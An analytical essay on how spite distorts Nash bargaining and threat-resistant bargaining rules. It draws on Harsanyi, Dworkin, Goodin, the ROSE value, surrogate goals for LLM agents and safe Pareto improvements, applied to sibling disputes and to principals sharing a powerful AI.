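The Nash solution rewards spite because it treats a wish to see the other party poorer like any other wish. An arbitrator could ignore that wish and calculate the bargain as if party 1's utility were x1 instead of x1 − s1·x2. Removing party 1's spite weight of 0.5 returns the siblings' split from 60:40 to 50:50.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested the same for AI. His slides on how a machine should serve many people at once, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), include the instruction to "zero out negative-altruism preferences" such as sadism, pride and envy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives malice as one reason not to build AI that simply satisfies whatever preferences people reveal by their behaviour. The proposal is much older than either. Its main defenders developed it for utilitarianism,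 the theory that the best policy is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, and only some of their arguments also apply to bargaining.

### The case for leaving spite out

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) recounts an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A government can either take money from a rich person and give it to a poor one, or let the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person ends up with the same utility either way, a welfarist rule must rank the two policies as equally good. The Nash solution is welfarist, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

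The utilitarian John Harsanyi thought that utilitarians could avoid this result. He wanted to count what people would prefer if they had all the facts and reasoned carefully, much as coherent extrapolated volition would. But malice might survive careful reasoning, so he also excluded "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our duty to satisfy other people's wishes rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. Harsanyi still included a malicious person in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

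In a negotiation, however, party 2 concedes 60 because party 1 could otherwise refuse to settle, not out of goodwill. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives an arbitrator, or the designers of a shared AI, a reason to ignore spite, but it gives no reason to expect that bargainers will ignore it on their own.

Other utilitarians saw no need for the exclusion. R. M. Hare argued that the troubling cases are unrealistic, because in real life the victims' suffering will outweigh the satisfaction of the people who hate them. Chang answers that one can always imagine enough haters per victim for their combined satisfaction to exceed the suffering. In Nash bargaining, Hare's defence fails even with a single spiteful party. A utilitarian would forbid principal 1 to impose a loss of 200 on principal 2 for a satisfaction worth 20. Under the Nash solution, principal 1 gains from being ready to impose that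 loss, and gains more when the loss to principal 2 would be larger.

Chang reports that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between *personal* preferences, about what one gets oneself, and *external* preferences, about what others get. A white applicant may favour a law school that excludes Black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin wanted utilitarians to count only personal preferences.

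Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, defends leaving spiteful preferences out of the count, using the example of a woman called Sarah. A community counts everyone's preferences equally, but many of its members love Sarah and want hers to count twice. If the government counts that wish too, Sarah gets almost what she would have got under a constitution that openly favoured her. Counting a Nazi's wish that Jews have less because they are Jews distorts the result in the opposite direction. Dworkin thinks that counting this wish is a contradiction. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so it implies that the Nazi's theory is false and that officials should oppose it. They can't also have a duty to help put that theory into effect.

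Dworkin allows one exception. A "thin" theory that covers only how people with rival political views should choose a constitution could give the Nazi's preferences equal weight without contradicting itself, because it includes no claim about which view is just. The Nash solution looks like a theory of this kind. It involves no judgment about what the siblings deserve, so his charge of contradiction doesn't apply to it. But the charge would apply to designers who called an AI's objective fair because it came from a Nash bargain that counted spite.

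In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) looks to a person's other preferences for reasons to exclude a given preference. One ingenious argument is that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so a policy that degraded everyone would spoil the sadist's own pleasure. This argument gives an arbitrator little help with party 1, who wants its sibling to be poorer and doesn't care about the sibling's dignity.

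A more useful justification is what Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up meddlesome wishes on condition that everyone else does. Two siblings who might otherwise try to out-hate each other before the talks would have good reason to agree to this. They have less reason once their spite weights are fixed. If the weights are equal, the split is 50:50 with or without the exclusion. If they differ, the more spiteful sibling loses from the exclusion and gets nothing in return. Reciprocal forbearance can therefore justify the rule to people who don't yet know which of them will be more spiteful, but not to a party 1 who already knows.

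### Does the exclusion treat the parties equally?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring some of a person's preferences *under*counts that person. Party 1 could make this complaint in the siblings' case. Both siblings would accept any split that gives Party 1 between 40 and 80. Party 1 gets 60, the midpoint, when its spite counts, but only 50 when its spite is ignored, which leaves its sibling three quarters of the amount they were bargaining over.

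Dworkin replied that Hart was thinking of preferences as votes. Someone who casts a vote for Sarah has used it up, and could fairly complain if officials threw it away. But a person who adds a wish about Sarah to the calculation keeps the same weight behind every other wish and gains influence overall. Likewise, if party 1's spite is excluded, its wish for money still counts as much as a selfish party's would.

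Excluding spiteful preferences answers the complaint only for someone who already thinks that a wish for money and a wish for a sibling's loss have different standing. Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, but Chang points out that it looks like double counting only if one has decided on other grounds that they shouldn't count. Chang still excludes them, on the ground that concern for everyone's equal interests is what makes utilitarianism attractive. People who don't share that ideal have no reason to accept the exclusion. This is awkward for coherent extrapolated volition, whose appeal was supposed to be that people who disagree about morality could all accept it in advance.

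The defenders also disagree about how much to exclude. Suppose party 1 is kind instead of spiteful, and values each unit its sibling gets at half a unit of its own. The Nash solution then gives party 1 only 20, no more than it would have after the lawsuit, because it is so eager to spare its sibling the cost. Harsanyi's original list covered only antisocial preferences, so excluding them would not change this result. Dworkin's rule would also exclude the kindness and give party 1 50, which it could then share if it liked. Harsanyi later decided that all external preferences should be excluded.

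But Dworkin's rule can also go too far. He would ignore a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang notes that a planner who took this literally would see an environmentalist's recycling as a distortion to correct. Chang would count people's moral views when they shape what people want for their own lives, but not when people try to impose them on others.

### The spiteful party still has to sign

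Removing spite from an arbitrator's calculation doesn't remove it from party 1, who compares the proposed deal with failure and remains as spiteful as before. An equal division of the surplus gives each party D/2 more than it would get if talks failed. Party 1 enjoys its own gain and resents the other's, so its utility changes by

D/2 − s1·D/2 = (1 − s1)·D/2

This is positive only if s1 is below 1. If s1 is above 1, party 1 would rather let the talks fail, regardless of the disagreement point or the size of the surplus.

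For the siblings, with a selfish party 2 and no second suit, the results are:

| Spite weight s1 | Party 1's share if spite counts | Party 1's utility gain from 50:50 over the lawsuit | Party 1's break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | −30 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | −120 | 70 |

With a spite weight of 2, party 1 turns down 50:50 and the siblings end up with 20 each. If party 1's spite had counted, they would have settled at 70:30. Excluding it was meant to protect party 2, but it leaves party 2 with 20 instead of 30.

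Spite on both sides makes this worse, because an equal division needs each weight, not just their product, to be below 1. Weights of 2 and 0.4 allow a deal at about 61:39 but not at 50:50.

The arbitrator could compromise by starting from 50:50 and conceding only enough to get party 1 to sign. With a spite weight of 2, party 1 would get just over 60, and party 2 would keep almost 40 instead of 30. This is probably the best an arbitrator can do without the power to impose a settlement. But spite would again increase party 1's share when its weight is above 1, and a selfish party 1 that could pass as very spiteful would get the same 60.

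A judge who can divide the estate without party 1's consent doesn't face this problem. Governments negotiating over an AI have no such judge, so a spiteful government can hold out unless the others can go ahead without its agreement.

The limit also falls quickly as the number of parties grows. Even if only one of n principals is spiteful, that principal will sign an equal division only if its weight on spite is below 1/(n − 1), the same limit as when all of them are spiteful. An arbitrator could therefore safely ignore some weights in a dispute between two siblings that would prevent an equal division among a dozen states.

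### Spite after the talks fail

Principal 1, with its spite weight of 0.1, is well below the limit of 1 for two principals, so the exclusion ought to work in the lottery for control of the AI. Whether it does depends on where the designers apply it. If they leave spite out of the agreement but let the winner of the lottery do as it likes, principal 1 will still impose the loss of 200 if it wins. The disagreement point stays at (50, −50), and an equal division of the surplus gives principal 1

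80 + (50 − (−50))/2 = 130

The four combinations are:

| Principal 1's share of 160 | Winner can act on spite | Winner can't act on spite |
|---|---|---|
| Spite counts in the agreement | 137.3 | 82.7 |
| Spite left out of the agreement | 130 | 80 |

Excluding the winner's spiteful preferences provides nearly all the protection. Designers who can exclude spite in only one place should therefore exclude it there. They would have to remove it completely, because giving spite any weight above zero makes a threat credible if the person making it would lose nothing by carrying it out.

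In coherent extrapolated volition, the lottery is imaginary, so the designers can simply stipulate that no winner acts on spite. They can't do that in a real race for control. Goodin notes that laundering a preference means disregarding a vote or a demand, and doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. He calls this an *input filter*. An *output filter*, such as a legal right, rules out certain outcomes no matter who wants them. Goodin prefers input filters because a state that weighs degrading wishes at all has already disrespected its citizens. But only an output filter can restrain a principal who may actually win control of a powerful AI.

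Without one, an arbitrator might still propose 80:80, as if neither winner would do any harm. Compared with the lottery that would really take place, principal 1 would gain 30 from this offer and principal 2 would gain 130, so principal 1 would sign only if its spite weight were below 30/130, or about 0.23. With a weight of 0.1, principal 1 signs, and principal 2 keeps its 80. Ignoring the threat can therefore work against a mildly spiteful opponent, but the limit on its spite weight is much lower than 1 and falls as the possible harm grows.

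### Telling spite from justice

So far the arbitrator has known party 1's spite weight. In practice, a party that wants to see another suffer will rarely call that desire spite. It may say that it wants justice, that it needs to deter future wrongs, or that God requires the punishment, and it may believe what it says.

Cederborg's fanatics, who want to punish heretics out of sincere conviction, show how hard it is to write a rule that excludes spiteful preferences. Harsanyi's list consists of hostile feelings, but a fanatic may have none of them and may even pity the heretics. Goodin thinks people censor themselves somewhat when they decide together, because selfish arguments sound out of place in public, but he admits that "principled malevolence" would get past this self-censorship. Dworkin's rule does exclude the fanatics' wish, since it is about what happens to others, but it also excludes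 a theft victim's wish that the thief pay a fine.

A party can also present an external preference as a personal one. Chang notes that if "good" is defined broadly enough, any external preference becomes a preference for some good of one's own. Party 1 might demand the family house, saying only that it would like to live there, when its reason is that its sibling loves the place.

An arbitrator can't tell from bargaining behaviour whether a party's wish to see the other lose is unprovoked spite or a desire to punish a past wrong. Suppose one version of party 1 hates its sibling for no reason, and another wants the sibling to lose money as punishment for an old betrayal. If both put a weight of 0.5 on the sibling's losses, both have a break-even share of 40 and will make the same choice from any menu the arbitrator offers. Offering a gamble on the lawsuit could distinguish a spiteful party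 from a selfish one, but both versions would respond to it in the same way. They differ only in what they would have wanted if the sibling had behaved better, so the arbitrator needs evidence about the past.

Knowing people's minds better might not be enough either. Dworkin considers people who object to pornographic posters in the street, partly from personal taste, partly from worry about their children and partly from disapproval of their neighbours. He argues that nobody could separate these motives even with unlimited information, because our vocabulary for them is too coarse. If he is right, an AI that could read the two siblings' every thought would still need someone to tell it how to classify a mixture of grief, greed and moral outrage.

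Dworkin saw two ways to handle mixed motives. A society can ignore them all as tainted, or it can count them only where the people on the losing side would suffer no serious damage. He chose the second for the posters, since ignoring every mixed motive would also be unfair to people with legitimate reasons. Under the same rule, party 1 in a negotiation might be allowed to hold out for an apology, but not for its sibling's ruin.

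Some wishes to punish probably deserve weight, but an arbitrator can often give them weight without counting anyone's pleasure in another's loss. This is easier when the purpose is deterrence. If fining party 2 would stop other relatives from cheating party 1 later, the money party 1 saves is a material payoff and belongs in x1.

An arbitrator can consider claims of justice as claims about what each party is owed. Hart asked whether it was wrong to count the wishes of the English liberals who supported the repeal of laws against homosexual relationships in 1967. Dworkin answered that the liberals never argued that the number of people who wanted repeal made it just, and that the case for it would have been as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it. Similarly, suppose party 2 secretly sold a painting worth 10 that belonged to their sibling, party 1. The arbitrator can order party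 2 to repay the 10, perhaps with a fixed penalty, and party 1 would receive the same amount whether forgiving or furious.

The fanatics would reply that the heretics owe a penalty too. An arbitrator can reject this claim only by judging that heresy is not a wrong, and the procedure is then no longer neutral between the parties' moral views. I can't think of a wording of the rule that avoids this.

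Where the spiteful are a majority, the rule also needs their consent, because, as Goodin concedes, any limit on majority rule ultimately depends on the majority's acquiescence. He finds it encouraging that Americans have made so few serious attempts to repeal constitutional rights, even though many of them have a low opinion of particular ones. This may be partly because people put up with limits that also protect them. But that can't explain why majorities tolerate rules that protect small minorities whose forbearance they will never need. To explain this, Goodin falls back on the moral principles that people have made their own.

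## Bargaining rules and policies that resist threats

A selfish party 1 would threaten the second suit only to get a better deal, but with a spite weight of 0.5, party 1 would also want to carry out the threat. Most rules theorists have proposed against threats rely on the threatener not wanting to carry them out, so they protect party 2 much better from a selfish sibling than from a spiteful one.

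### Falling back on what each party would really do

In Nash's threat game, as in the CoCo value, each party picks its fallback action for its effect on the deal. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposes counting a fallback action only if it is the best one for the party taking it, given what the other party does. The parties then split the surplus over that fallback equally. A selfish party 1 would not sue if the talks failed, so its threat drops out and its share falls from 56 to 50.

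This means giving up a condition behind the CoCo value, namely that an extra option never leaves a party worse off. Diffractor argues against the condition using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel will win against any sensible opponent. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could expect that driver to swerve some of the time, so having the option to swerve leaves the driver worse off. Similarly, someone might pay a lot to avoid harm that an opponent can't help doing, but that doesn't give them a reason to pay an opponent who could choose not to do it.

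Diffractor's fallback is a *correlated equilibrium*. A shared random signal, like a traffic light, assigns each party an action, and neither gains by deviating if the other complies. Computers can find such equilibria quickly, but a game may have a great many of them, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose. In Chicken, one driver always swerving is an equilibrium, and so is the other driver always swerving, so the two would have to bargain over the fallback before they could bargain over anything else.

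The siblings don't have this problem, but they are spiteful. With a spite weight of 0.5, suing is party 1's best action once talks have failed, so party 1 still gets 70.7 if the split takes spite into account. Of the three bands of threats, the rule removes those that need commitment and keeps those that a spiteful party would carry out without it.

One of Diffractor's readers objected that parties would have an extra reason to change their preferences before the talks, to move the equilibrium closer to the threat they would have liked to make. The reader didn't think this was a very strong argument, since the scheme doesn't seem to reward honesty about preferences anyway. But the incentive is large for the siblings, because a selfish party 1 could raise its share from 50 to about 68.6 by becoming just spiteful enough to sue.

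The same reader suggested using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point. That is hard to observe if the parties always agree. It also would not help party 2, because a second suit follows when talks with a spiteful sibling break down.

Johannes Treutlein compares equilibrium and threat disagreement points in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In one example, two players get 3 each if both do what is best for themselves. One of them can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If it can commit to that action, the Nash solution gives it 4.75 and the other player 2.5, which is less than the other player would have got without bargaining. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each player 4.

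A spite weight above 1/6 undoes this improvement. The harmful action then becomes the threatener's best response, so the equilibrium is the point that a selfish player could reach only by commitment. With a spite weight of 0.2, the Nash solution leaves the victim with 2.

Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, which counts against using the threat point as the disagreement point. Treutlein also shows that using the equilibrium point can leave no stable agreement. Suppose three players would get equilibrium payoffs of 5, 5 and 15 if each acted alone, and a deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. The first two could instead pursue a goal they share, which would give them 8 each and cut the third player's payoff to 5. No possible deal gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so no agreement is stable if everyone must get at least their equilibrium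 payoff. The third player's loss in this example involves no spite or threats, because it only loses a benefit it used to get by luck.

Treutlein suggests a lower fallback, which is the most a player can get for itself if the others make the efficient deals among themselves that are worst for that player. The third player's fallback would then be 5. This definition excludes harm that benefits nobody. But an efficient deal can include harm that a spiteful player enjoys, so a spiteful group could still lower an outsider's fallback.

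### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a rule with more resistance to threats, the *ROSE value* (short for random-order surplus extraction), which Treutlein recommends for further study. In its simplest form, it requires that two parties can pay each other and know each other's payoffs. Imagine that a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action, expects the second mover to respond selfishly, and pays it just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. If party 1 moves first, it gets

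E1 = (largest total) − (the most party 2 could get by responding selfishly)

and it chooses the action that makes this difference as large as possible. Party 2 gets the rest of T, the largest total the two can produce together. If party 2 moves first, it gets E2, defined in the same way, and party 1 gets T − E2. Party 1's average is

(T + E1 − E2)/2

Suppose party 1 now has a button that destroys $1,000 of party 2's money and costs nothing to press. If party 1 presses it while moving first, the largest total and the most that party 2 could get both fall by $1,000, so E1 stays the same. E2 also stays the same, because a selfish party 1 has no reason to press the button in response to anything party 2 does. The button is therefore worth nothing to party 1 under the ROSE value, compared with $500 under the CoCo value.

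That result doesn't survive spite. As in the CoCo calculation for spiteful parties, one first has to divide party 1's utility by 1 + s1. After this adjustment, destroying z dollars lowers the largest total by only z/(1 + s1), because party 1 enjoys the loss, while it still lowers party 2's best payoff by z. E1 therefore rises by

s1·z/(1 + s1)

and E2 falls by the same amount, since party 2 has to compensate party 1 for leaving the button alone. The button is now worth exactly the smallest payment that party 1 would accept for not pressing it. For a button that destroys $1,000 of a selfish party's money, the results are:

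| Owner's spite weight | Gain under Nash's threat game | Gain under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $545 | $91 |
| 0.5 | $667 | $333 |
| 1 | $750 | $500 |

Diffractor accepts that someone who slightly enjoys pressing such a button should get slightly more. The problem is that the payment grows with the harm as well as the enjoyment. Someone with a spite weight of 0.01 would get about $10 for this button, but nearly $10 million for one that destroys a billion dollars.

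Diffractor also warns that the ROSE value resists only a narrow class of threats. In these threats, party 1 presses the button whatever party 2 does, but most threats are to do harm only if the other side refuses. Suppose the siblings can make final offers and the selfish party 1 moves first. It can demand the whole estate and commit to the second suit if party 2 refuses. Party 2 would get nothing either way, so party 1 gets 100. Without the second suit, party 1 would have had to leave party 2 with 20. If party 2 moves first, it needs to leave party 1 only 20. Averaged over the two orders, party 1 gets 60, more than the 56 it gets in Nash's threat game, because the cost of suing no longer weakens its position.

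In return, the ROSE value limits how much a party can gain from a worse threat. If the suit did 1,000 in harm instead of 20, party 1 still couldn't demand more than the whole estate, and its average would still be 60, compared with 546 in Nash's threat game.

A spiteful party 1 still gets 70.7. When party 2 moves first, it has to leave party 1 its break-even share of 41.3, and the average of 41.3 and 100 is 70.7. Diffractor doubts that the ROSE value is the final answer, and has a fully satisfying proof that it is the only reasonable rule just for the case where one party can do nothing except pay.

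### Accepting unfair offers only sometimes

A party can also discourage unfair demands without any agreed rule, by refusing some of them at random. Suppose two people play the ultimatum game with 12 to divide. If the responder thinks 6:6 is fair and refuses everything worse, an honest disagreement about fairness will leave both with nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests instead accepting a 7:5 demand with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6, so they do better by offering 6:6, but the responder still gets 5 from a 7:5 demand about six times out of seven.

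This calculation leaves out what a spiteful proposer gains from refusals. With a spite weight of s, a proposer values the fair split at 6 − 6s and an accepted 7:5 demand at 7 − 5s. A refusal is worth zero, since both get nothing. The demand is unattractive only if the responder accepts it with a probability below

6(1 − s)/(7 − 5s)

For s = 0.5, this is 3/4.5, or 2/3. Larger demands require more refusals:

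| Demand out of 12 | Selfish proposer | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 83% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 71% | 50% |
| 9 | 67% | 62% | 40% |
| 12 | 50% | 45% | 25% |

At s = 1, the proposer values the fair split no more than a refusal. The responder must therefore refuse unfair offers with certainty to remove the proposer's gain from making them, and this only leaves the proposer indifferent between a fair and an unfair offer. When s is above 1, the proposer prefers a refusal to a fair deal, so no policy of refusing unfair offers can deter it from making them.

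Underestimating a proposer's spite can lose the responder money. If the responder uses the acceptance probabilities meant for a selfish proposer against one with s = 0.5, the spiteful proposer does best by demanding all 12. The responder gives in about half the time, so the demand is worth about 6 to the proposer, compared with 3 for the fair split. The policy still holds the proposer's expected money to 6, as intended, but the responder gets nothing. Overestimating spite leads to too many refusals. Someone who honestly thought 7:5 was fair would be refused a third of the time instead of a seventh.

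The same method works against threats. If a selfish party 1 has committed to the second suit and demands 56 when 50 would be fair, party 2 can make the demand unprofitable by giving in just under 86% of the time, since each refusal leaves party 1 with 12 and party 2 with nothing. If party 1 has a spite weight of 0.5, it values 56 at 34, the two lawsuits at 12 and the fair split at 25, so party 2 has to give in less than 59% of the time.

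Some supporters of this approach would not call the spiteful party's suit a threat. For them, a threat is a warning that the threatener will do something it would rather not do. A warning that it will do what it wants to do anyway is more like a bank's notice that it will repossess the house if the mortgage goes unpaid. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the advice to resist threats doesn't help party 2 here, because the spiteful party 1 will want to sue whether or not party 2 has a policy of resisting.

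Even selfish opponents cause difficulties. A proposer who can make a second offer might demand 11 of the 12, which the responder accepts about 55% of the time, and offer the fair split if refused. That earns the proposer about 8.7 on average. The responder can prevent this by ignoring later offers, but will then miss deals that become possible when either side learns something new. A proposer could also commit to demanding 7 whatever the responder's policy is, and it isn't clear why the responder's commitment should come first.

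### Giving threats a harmless target

If a party can't stop others from threatening it, it may be able to change what they threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who deliberately adopts a new aim, called a *surrogate goal*. She comes to care a great deal about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her, and if she refuses to pay, the result is a harmless sphere. People can hardly change what they care about like this, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI.

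The extortionist must find the surrogate threat at least as attractive as the real one. Baumann argues that it ideally should not be more attractive, since that would make extortion more profitable. The victim therefore loses resources as before, and gains only when someone carries out a threat.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested ways to give language models a surrogate goal. In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent should respond the same way if she threatens to burn $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly surrogate. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it on example responses worked much better, and so did a three-step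 procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the real one and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

These tests concern the victim's side. Spite breaks Oesterheld and colleagues' assumption about the threatener, which is that it would have no interest in doing the harm if it weren't for the negotiation. Carrying out a threat that costs c and does harm h changes party 1's utility by s1·h − c, while burning the same amount of money changes it by −c, so a party with any spite prefers carrying out the threat to burning the money.

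The victim could make up the difference by taking a cheaper surrogate equally seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests a small discount of this kind to reward threateners for the risk of switching. For a spiteful threatener, the surrogate can cost at most c − s1·h. If party 1 has a spite weight (s1) of 0.5 and its threat would cost it 15 (c) and do 20 in harm (h), it would accept a surrogate that costs up to 5. The second suit costs only 8, so party 1 would have to gain at least 2 from carrying out its surrogate. Surrogate goals can therefore replace threats that need commitment, but not threats that a spiteful party wants to carry out.

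Setting the discount also requires knowing how spiteful the threatener is, because a discount large enough for a spiteful threatener would make extortion easier for a selfish one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information about how attractive different threats are as one of two main obstacles, and this obstacle exists even without spite.

Paying party 1 to drop the suit would do what burning money can't. Once talks have failed, a payment of 1.33 from party 2 is worth 2 to party 1, as much as the suit. A slightly larger payment, in return for an enforceable promise not to sue, would make both siblings better off, leaving them with about 21.3 and 18.7 instead of 12 and 0. Researchers call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves every party at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. Surrogate goals are another example.

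Party 1 would still have a reason to object, because if both siblings expected the payment, party 2 would have much less to fear from failed bargaining, and party 1's share of the estate would fall from 70.7 to 61.3. Party 1 would agree in advance only if party 2 kept bargaining as if the second suit would follow. A safe Pareto improvement can thus make failure less destructive, but it doesn't change the profits from extortion.

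DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, work out when parties would want such an arrangement. In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's code. In one example, two AI assistants have to choose the same one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both principals get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite. Programs that renegotiate would also make these demands, but would switch to the third time if the demands clashed.

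DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party does at least as well by submitting a program that renegotiates, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to. A selfish party has little reason to punish this, but a spiteful one might refuse to renegotiate at all, because renegotiation would also benefit the other side. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree that, if talks fail, both will try to seize control without the device. An agent that wanted the device only as leverage would gain from this agreement, but one that hated the other enough would not.

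A version of Chicken shows that even slight spite can spoil an improvement designed for selfish players. In the game from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to play with tokens instead, and to let the result decide what they do and pay in the real game. Each then gets −2 if they crash and 4 if they both swerve, and a player who swerves alone gets 3. No outcome is worse for either player and the incentives are unchanged, so selfish players should accept the agreement whatever they expect to happen.

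The winner of a 5:1 outcome still gets 5, but the loser now gets 3 instead of 1. A player with a spite weight of 0.5 counts the loser's gain of 2 as a loss of 1. If this player is confident that the other will swerve, it prefers the original game, even with the possibility of a crash.

A different arrangement might still satisfy such a player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on the outcome, a safe improvement exists in essentially every game except *constant-sum* ones, where one side's gain is always the other's equal loss. A game between two players with spite weights of 1 is constant-sum, so the result does not cover it.

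### Guaranteed minimums and vetoes

A limit on the harm anyone may do to a party works whether the other side is spiteful, selfish or convinced that it is doing justice, so designers don't need to know the motive. In the lottery for control of a shared AI, principal 1, with a spite weight of 0.1, could impose a loss of 200 on principal 2 if it won, and this raised its share of the 160 to about 137. If the AI's designers guarantee that no winner can push the loser below zero, principal 1's share falls to 82.7, the same as if it had no means of doing harm. A guarantee of −50 would reduce its share to about 96. Each one-unit rise in the guaranteed minimum adds about 0.27 to principal 2's share.

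They do need the power to enforce the minimum. Where nobody has that power, the programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe can produce a weaker guarantee. They show that, under similar assumptions about what each side believes, parties will always be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each principal. The offer is safe to make because it never gives the other side more than complete surrender would, so it doesn't tempt them to bargain harder.

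Spite can make it worthless to guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. Suppose fanatics want heretics to suffer the cruellest punishment an AI could devise, and want this more than anything else. That punishment is efficient, because any change would leave the fanatics worse off, so the guarantee gives the heretics no more than they would get under the punishment.

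Even a minimum that everyone respects can cost the parties agreements, because people take more risks when failure is less frightening. Suppose party 2 must again make a final offer without knowing whether party 1 is selfish or has a spite weight of 0.5, and thinks spite 30% likely. The risk of the second suit then makes it play safe by offering 41.3 and keeping 58.7. Now let a court guarantee party 2 the 20 it would have after the first lawsuit. Offering 40 would leave it with 60 for certain, but offering barely more than 20 gives it an average of

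0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

so it takes the gamble. The guarantee has made party 2 better off, but 30% of these disputes now end in a lawsuit that destroys 60, and before the guarantee none did.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the same danger in safe Pareto improvements. Parties may start with higher demands because they expect failed bargaining to do less harm, and this may lead others to refuse to take part. One remedy it considers is for each party to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement.

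A veto gives the protected party control over the minimum. Suppose principal 1 wants the shared AI to build a power station that is worth 40 to it but would cost principal 2, who lives next door, 15. If principal 2 has a veto over anything that harms it, principal 1 has to pay for permission. With two selfish principals, the Nash price is 27.5, halfway between 15 and 40, and both gain.

The veto protects principal 2 from others' spite, but principal 2 can also use it as leverage to profit from its own spite. If principal 2 resents its neighbour's profit with a spite weight of 0.5, the least it will accept rises from 15 to 23.3, and the Nash price rises to 31.7.

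Designers could forbid principals from selling their vetoes. This would stop a stronger party from bullying a weaker one into giving up its protection, and stop the fanatics from buying some heretics' votes by promising to spare them. But it would also prevent the power station and its total gain of 25.

With many principals, what a veto covers matters more than whether principals can sell it. If each of 100 principals has an independent 1% chance of vetoing a project, only about 37% of projects go ahead. A veto limited to direct harm to a principal's own people and property would block far fewer projects than one that covered anything a principal dislikes. A spiteful principal will claim that its neighbour's prosperity harms it, so somebody needs the authority to reject that claim.
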